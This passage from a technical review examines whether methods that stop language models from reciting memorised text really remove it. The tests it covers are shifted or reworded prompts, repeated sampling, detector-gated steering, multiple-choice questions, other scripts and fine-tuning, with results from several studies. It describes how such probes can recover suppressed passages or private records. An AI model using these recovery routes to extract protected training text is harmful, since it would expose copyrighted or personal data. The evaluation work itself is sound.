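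Memorisation sinks also require every copy of a passage to have the same identifier. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. Real training data contains many near-duplicates, such as a news story that several websites have edited slightly, and a developer would have to recognise them as the same text before training. An existing model would have to be retrained to use the method.

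## Whether blocked text returns under another prompt

An intervention can stop a model from reproducing a memorised passage without harming its other abilities, yet fail when the prompt changes. Testing other prompts also helps show whether the intervention removed the passage from the weights or only suppressed it. If the passage returns, it was still in the weights, unless the new prompt included so much of it that any model could complete the rest. If the passage doesn't return, it may have been removed, or a prompt that hasn't been tested may still recover it.

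### Passages planted in one of two matched models

Huang and colleagues gave an early and detailed account of why a model might still reproduce a memorised passage when the prompt changes. They inserted passages into the training data of one Pythia model in each matched pair. Each passage was 256 tokens long and came from a web page newer than the Pile, so neither model could have been trained on it before. The researchers also inserted copies with the tokens in random order.

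With one exception, the models memorised longer stretches of the natural passages than of the shuffled ones. Later checkpoints, which are better at language, memorised more of both. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model doesn't simply link each passage to a distinctive string, because shuffled passages, which are full of such strings, should then be easy to recall.

They next looked for the parts of the prompt that a recitation depends on. While a 160-million-parameter model recited, they replaced its internal state at one prompt token and one layer with a state from random text, then checked whether the next memorised token changed. They repeated this across the prompt tokens and layers. The further the recitation had gone, the fewer tokens depended on any state in the prompt. Some depended on ordinary structure instead; for example, a closing bracket depended on its opening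 bracket. Where a token depended on the prompt, the dependence often persisted into the middle layers, which suggests the model was using something more abstract than the exact words.

Replacing one state at a time can miss information that several prompt tokens carry between them. By the twentieth token, the words the model has already written also identify the passage. The experiment therefore shows that the model has other information to draw on when it produces the later tokens, which would help it reproduce a passage despite a block aimed at one part of the prompt. It doesn't show that the later tokens are free of memorisation.

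Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the model that had memorised a passage into its twin, which had not been trained on it. They excluded the quarter of memorised tokens that the twin could predict unaided. Copying the last layer's state made the twin produce the next memorised token 85% of the time. This is mainly a check that the two models' states are interchangeable, since almost no computation follows the last layer. Copying any single layer's states very rarely made the twin produce four memorised tokens in a row.

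The researchers conclude that no state in the prompt encodes the whole passage. This doesn't rule out the compact trigger that Lasy and colleagues proposed, because a trigger copied into the twin would have no stored passage to retrieve.

The twins also allowed the researchers to estimate how much of a recitation uses ordinary language processing. They gave a component in the twin, such as an MLP block, the input it would have received in the other model, but kept the twin's own weights. They then calculated

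$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often the twin produces the memorised token when the component's output comes from the other model, $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often it does so when only the component's input comes from that model, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when neither does. If these are 60%, 40% and 10%, $R$ is 0.6, so giving the other model's input to a component that never learned the passage produces 60% of the increase that using the other model's output does.

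$R$ was above 50% in most layers. It was lowest, at about 30%, in the MLP blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, so the memorised information is probably most concentrated there. Even in these components, about a third of the effect came from weights that differ from the twin's only in their details. This is a reason to expect both side effects and incomplete removal, though the model was very small.

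### Shifted and reworded prompts

Huang and colleagues then tested whether existing methods had removed memorised passages from GPT-Neo-125m or had only stopped one prompt from triggering them. Before any intervention, the model continued each 50-token prompt with 50 memorised tokens. Two of the three methods trained the model to make a passage less likely, one by changing all the weights and the other by changing a small share of them. The third switched off neurons.

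For each passage, the researchers wrote about 1,000 altered prompts. Some started or stopped at a different point in the text, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens that matched the passage, using the best result from each kind of altered prompt.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
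| Training a small share of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two training methods, the share of passages that the model recited in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the shifted prompts. The shifted prompts include the original one, so the second figure counts every passage in the first. Among the passages that seemed blocked (78% of the total), 44% came back under another prompt.

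Taking the best of 1,000 attempts makes recovery more likely, and some shifted prompts contain up to 20 tokens of the continuation. The most useful control would be to give the same prompts to a matching model that had never seen the passages, but no such version of GPT-Neo exists. Even so, a model is unlikely to write 50 exact tokens of an unfamiliar text unless the text follows a template. For most of the recovered passages, the training methods had probably suppressed recitation without removing the text from the model.

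Switching off neurons kept the memorised text blocked more reliably when the prompt was altered, but the model often responded with repetitive text. This is weak evidence that the memorised text was removed, because a model that can't write properly would also fail to recite it.

*Don't Forget!* stopped recitation in Pythia models by zeroing very few weights, with little loss on other text, although Huang and colleagues had expected that blocking recitation would be very hard without making the model worse. Ghosal and colleagues later showed that training a model differently can keep much of the memorised text separate. Researchers have since tested blocks under far more varied conditions, including repeated sampling, questions, other languages and further training.

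### Rewriting what a neuron contributes

Hakimi and colleagues tested a block against many ways of generating text from the same prompt. Their method, Output Vector Editing, starts from the fact that the output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i$$

Here $a_i(h)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input $h$, and $v_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the running state in proportion to its response. Switching off a neuron sets $a_i$ to zero and loses everything it contributes. Hakimi and colleagues leave $a_i$ alone and rewrite $v_i$, so that the neuron pushes against one memorised token while its effect on all other tokens changes as little as possible. The change is

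$$\Delta v_i=\delta_i\,(WW^\top)^{-1}u_t$$

where $W$ is the matrix that converts the final state into token scores, $u_t$ is its column for the memorised token, and $\delta_i$ is the requested change in the neuron's push towards that token.

The edit achieves only a fraction of the requested change, and that fraction depends on the token. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a token's score and the researchers request a contribution of −20, a change of −21. If the fraction is 0.1, the actual change is −2.1 and the neuron now contributes −1.1. If it is 0.02, the change is −0.42 and the neuron still adds 0.58 to the score. When the edit was applied at only one position, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a typical fraction of at least 0.2.

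This is why the main version chooses its positions by expected effect. Zeroing the neurons it selected left 72% of passages recoverable, while rewriting them left 24.45%. The two methods also differ in strength, because zeroing only removes a neuron's push towards the token, while rewriting can reverse that push and make it several times larger.

The choice of test passages also affects how effective the method appears. Hakimi and colleagues started with 6,831 candidate passages but used only the 634 that OLMo-7B could reproduce on its own. The model typically matched only two tokens of a candidate before departing from the text, so a test on all of them would have counted thousands of passages as blocked by the edit when the model couldn't recite them anyway.

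### More attempts from the same prompt

Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 continuations for each passage: one by greedy decoding, five by beam search (which tracks several likely continuations at once), and 15 by random sampling. They compared their method with an earlier one, REVS, which edits the same kind of weights to lower a token's rank among the model's candidates.

| Test on OLMo-7B | Output Vector Editing | REVS |
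|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only, 634 passages | 14.51% recovered | 12.62% recovered |
| 21 continuations, 634 passages | 24.45% | 32.02% |
| 21 continuations, 100 passages | 25% | 28% |
| 76 continuations, the same 100 passages | 29% | 42% |

REVS looks slightly better than the other method under greedy decoding, but clearly worse when the model gets more attempts. A developer who tested only with greedy decoding would have chosen the less secure method for this model. Recovery was still rising for both methods at 76 attempts, and a chatbot with many users generates far more responses than that.

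Output Vector Editing's advantage over REVS didn't hold in other models. With the same settings, it left 90% of passages recoverable in OLMo-1B, 73% in SmolLM-360M and 58% in Llama2-7B, compared with 36%, 14% and 14% for REVS. However, editing a single passage with REVS lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on factual questions by almost 9 points on average.

All these tests start from the original prompt, so the 24.45% figure measures how well the edit holds under other decoding methods. It does not directly measure what happens when a prompt starts elsewhere or asks for the passage by name. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might recover more.

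Their other results give conflicting hints about what changing the prompt would do. About 91% of the edits were in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, and 44% were in the last one. By then the model has mostly chosen the next word, so the edits probably interfere with how it expresses the memorised text and leave the earlier retrieval intact. A prompt that led the model to express the text through other neurons could make the text reappear.

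However, the edited neurons also make the chosen word less likely in other contexts. The researchers collected unrelated sentences in which OLMo-7B had correctly predicted the same words. After the edit, it got 19% of these predictions wrong, compared with 4% after REVS. The block might therefore still work under some other prompts, because it partly suppresses the word itself.

Protecting many passages that way would make the model worse at predicting text. When the researchers applied edits for 100 passages to one copy of the model, only 3.7% remained recoverable, but perplexity rose from 16.6 by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits. REVS raised perplexity by at most 2.6 but left 26% recoverable.

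### Steering only where a detector fires

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's advantage on memorised text is concentrated at certain positions, and built an intervention that acts only where a detector fires. It changes the model's internal state during generation but not its weights, so it can suppress memorised text but not remove it from the model. The suppression may depend on the passages and prompts used to set it up.

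The method uses two directions in the internal state, a probe $u$ for detecting where to act and a steer $v$ for making the correction. At each position, it replaces the state $h$ with

$$h'=\begin{cases}h-\beta\,(u^\top h)\,v & \text{if } |u^\top h|>\epsilon\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $\epsilon$ the threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a strength of 0.5, a probe response of 3 would subtract $1.5v$, and a response of 1 would change nothing.

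To find the directions, the researchers compare the model with one that has had less exposure to the text. They collect the states $h_t$ at positions where the more exposed model has an advantage, and the gradients $g_t$, which show how to change each state to make the memorised tokens more likely. They then choose $u$ and $v$ to maximise

$$u^\top M v,\qquad M=\sum_t h_t g_t^\top$$

while holding the probe's average squared response on other positions fixed. Without that constraint, the best probe might simply respond strongly to everything. The second model is no longer needed once the directions are known. (Most of the tests on new text and prompts use a variant that contrasts the two groups of positions directly and corrects only for the part of the response above the threshold.)

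The intervention also works on memorised passages that weren't used to find the directions. In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers found the directions using 70% of a set of memorised sequences and tested them on the remaining 30%. The steered model reproduced 9.7% of these exactly, compared with 46% to 54% in other tests without steering. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 22 to 25.

It is much less clear that the detector identifies memorisation. In Pythia-2.8B it fired at least once in 97% of memorised sequences, but also in 78% of ordinary ones. A single firing is weak evidence, since a detector that fired at a random 10% of positions would fire at least once in over 98% of 40-token sequences. Requiring it to fire at two consecutive positions separates the groups better, with 89% of memorised sequences and 50% of ordinary ones meeting that criterion.

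In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on school maths problems, the detector fired on every memorised solution and on every new problem the model had solved correctly. Steering roughly halved the number of memorised solutions the model reproduced, but made it fail 21.5% of the new problems. Requiring the detector to fire at two positions in a row reduced those failures to 4.9%, but the model still reproduced 85% of the memorised solutions.

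How often the detector fires also depends on the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that it would fire at 10% of positions in the Pile, and it did so on new text from the Pile. It fired at 12.7% of positions in chat instructions and 3.8% in answers full of numbers. These texts aren't labelled for memorisation, so a developer who wanted to protect phone numbers couldn't tell whether the lower rate meant fewer false alarms or more missed memorisation.

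### Different requests for the same record

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they asked for memorised information. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems mixed with 100 invented customer records, each repeated three times, then requested the records in five ways. In some requests they asked for the whole record in different words, and in others for only part of it.

| Steering | Full records recovered, across wordings | Accuracy on new maths problems |
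|---|---|---|
| None | 77–79% | 61% |
| Weaker | 47–59% | 55% |
| Stronger | 0–1% | 22% |
| Stronger, two positions in a row | 33–43% | 47% |

The prompt's wording made fairly little difference at any strength of the block, which is direct evidence that this kind of block can still work when someone rephrases a request. But the setting that stopped nearly all recovery also reduced the model's accuracy in maths by almost two thirds. When each record appeared eight times in the data, 84% of the records could still be recovered at that setting with the original wording.

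In two tests on Pythia-2.8B with paraphrased prompts, steering reduced successful recovery of memorised passages from 16.4% to 5.1% and from 18.5% to 7.2%. The paper lists only the settings in which steering helped, so these figures don't show how often it failed.

Exact matching can also miss memorised content that a model rewords. With weak steering, the share of passages that Pythia-2.8B reproduced exactly fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of outputs that were very close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. In some cases, the model had apparently gone from reciting the passage to lightly rewording it, which might be enough to protect a poem but not somebody's medical history. Stronger steering reduced both exact and close matches.

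### A question in place of a continuation

A more demanding test is to block an answer in sentence completion, then ask for it in a multiple-choice question. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 16 or 64 athletes, they trained the models to name the wrong sport when completing a fixed sentence, then asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question.

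Guo and colleagues compared ways of selecting which parts of the model to train. One was to trace which parts have the largest effect on the output, which is also how Lasy and colleagues found their circuits. Another was to find the MLP blocks where information about the athlete's sport first enters the model's internal state, a stage Guo and colleagues call fact lookup.

All the methods could change the completed sentence, but only the edits to fact lookup carried over well to multiple choice. With those edits, models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than with any other method. After edits guided by the output, a simple classifier could still identify the true sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

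According to the researchers, tracing the output tends to find components that turn a stored fact into an answer in a particular format. Another format can use other components to reach the same fact. The model's weights changed, but the fact was clearly suppressed rather than removed, so editing the weights does not by itself count as removal.

The choice of components made much less difference when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in basketball, baseball or football. It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to recited text, because the model has an obvious point at which to look up a fact about an athlete, when it reads the name, but may draw on memory many times during a recitation. Still, Lasy and colleagues selected edges by their effect on the next token of a continuation, so their circuits might fail when the prompt is a question.

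Paraphrased questions seem to be a much easier test of unlearning than questions in a different format. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares unlearning methods in models that take both images and text. In one set of results, SimNPO appears to have made the model forget 99.7% of the targeted items, both with the original questions and with paraphrases. With discriminative questions, which ask the model to judge or choose an answer, the figure was 15.3%. RAZOR's figures for original, paraphrased and discriminative questions were 94%, 93% and 7%, while HFRU's were at least 96% for all three.

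Some of the lower scores may not mean that anything survived, because a model that has forgotten everything will still get half of two-choice questions right by guessing. But guessing can't explain the first two models' scores of 85% and 93% on these questions.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three families of language model and found that simple changes to the prompt could defeat some of them. Newer evaluations include such changes. *Cascade* (2026) uses five versions of each of 400 questions, ranging from a paraphrase to an indirect question or a partial clue. It collects 4,400 answers per model and averages the success rates over the five versions. If the blocked text is a password, the worst result matters more than this average, because a block that failed completely on one version and held on the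 other four would have an average failure rate of only 20%.

How the model learned the information may also affect whether a block generalises. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on facts in either one wording or several. In 44 of 48 comparisons, later unlearning worked as well or better when the model had learned from several wordings. A model that recites a passage has usually been trained on it many times in the same words. If the finding extends to such passages, they could be harder to unlearn than facts, but the experiment didn't test recitation.

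### Another language or script

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated a set of English questions about invented authors into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet. They made a model forget a tenth of the facts in one language, then tested it on the same facts in the others.

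A model passed if a statistical test found no clear difference (a p-value above 0.1) between its answers and those of a model that had never learned the facts. Huang and colleagues' twins provide the same standard of removal for memorised passages.

When Lizzo and Heck removed the facts from Llama 3 in English, the removal worked in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Since both are Hindi, the difference seems to come more from the script than from the language. Removing the facts in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not work reliably in the other languages.

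Translation errors are unlikely to explain this, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the Hindi examples they checked. The pass mark is a more serious weakness. In English, the method Lizzo and Heck used scored 0.257 on Llama 3 and the next best scored 0.084, so a modest change in the evidence could turn a pass into a failure. Also, a high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference.

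Experiments on the weights may explain the pattern. The parts of the weight space that encode the facts in different languages overlap heavily, and a smaller part is specific to each language. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language. An intervention that blocks text under every prompt would similarly need to target whatever the prompts have in common. A circuit found using only continuations in one language could include that common part, or only the part specific to those continuations.

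Lizzo and Heck's result concerns invented facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, and a fact keeps its content in translation. A Hindi translation of a German song lyric is a different text, so the closest equivalent for recitation would be to ask in Hindi for the original German words. The result is a reason to run that test, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

### Further training

Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its release, which can bring back text that no longer appears under any ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning is also a good test of removal, because if a model has really lost a set of unrelated facts, teaching it half of them again shouldn't restore the other half.

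Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes whose facts had been edited, then tested it on the rest. Models whose edited components were chosen by tracing the output recovered up to 63% of the facts left out of the retraining. Models edited at fact lookup recovered only about 20%. If these figures are plain accuracies, guessing among the three possible sports would give about a third, so the 20% is no evidence that the original facts came back.

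This contrast comes from one task. On a broader set of facts, retraining restored almost nothing whichever components the researchers had edited, so the test did not show a difference between the methods. When they had changed the facts for a whole sport at once, retraining restored them easily in every case, but a model that has just learned that all the other athletes play basketball can infer the sport of the remaining ones.

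*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning restored most of the verbatim recitation of copyrighted books that alignment training had suppressed in Llama-3.1-405B. A model can therefore stop reciting books almost entirely and still contain their text. This doesn't show that a circuit edit would fail in the same way, because alignment training teaches a model how to behave and doesn't target a circuit.

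The same approach would work for edits that change the weights, such as Output Vector Editing. Researchers could block a set of unrelated passages, fine-tune the edited model on half of them, and measure how much of the other half it then reproduces. They could fine-tune a twin model, not previously trained on any of the passages, in the same way. If the edited model reproduced more of the other half than the twin did, the edit had left some of the text in the model.
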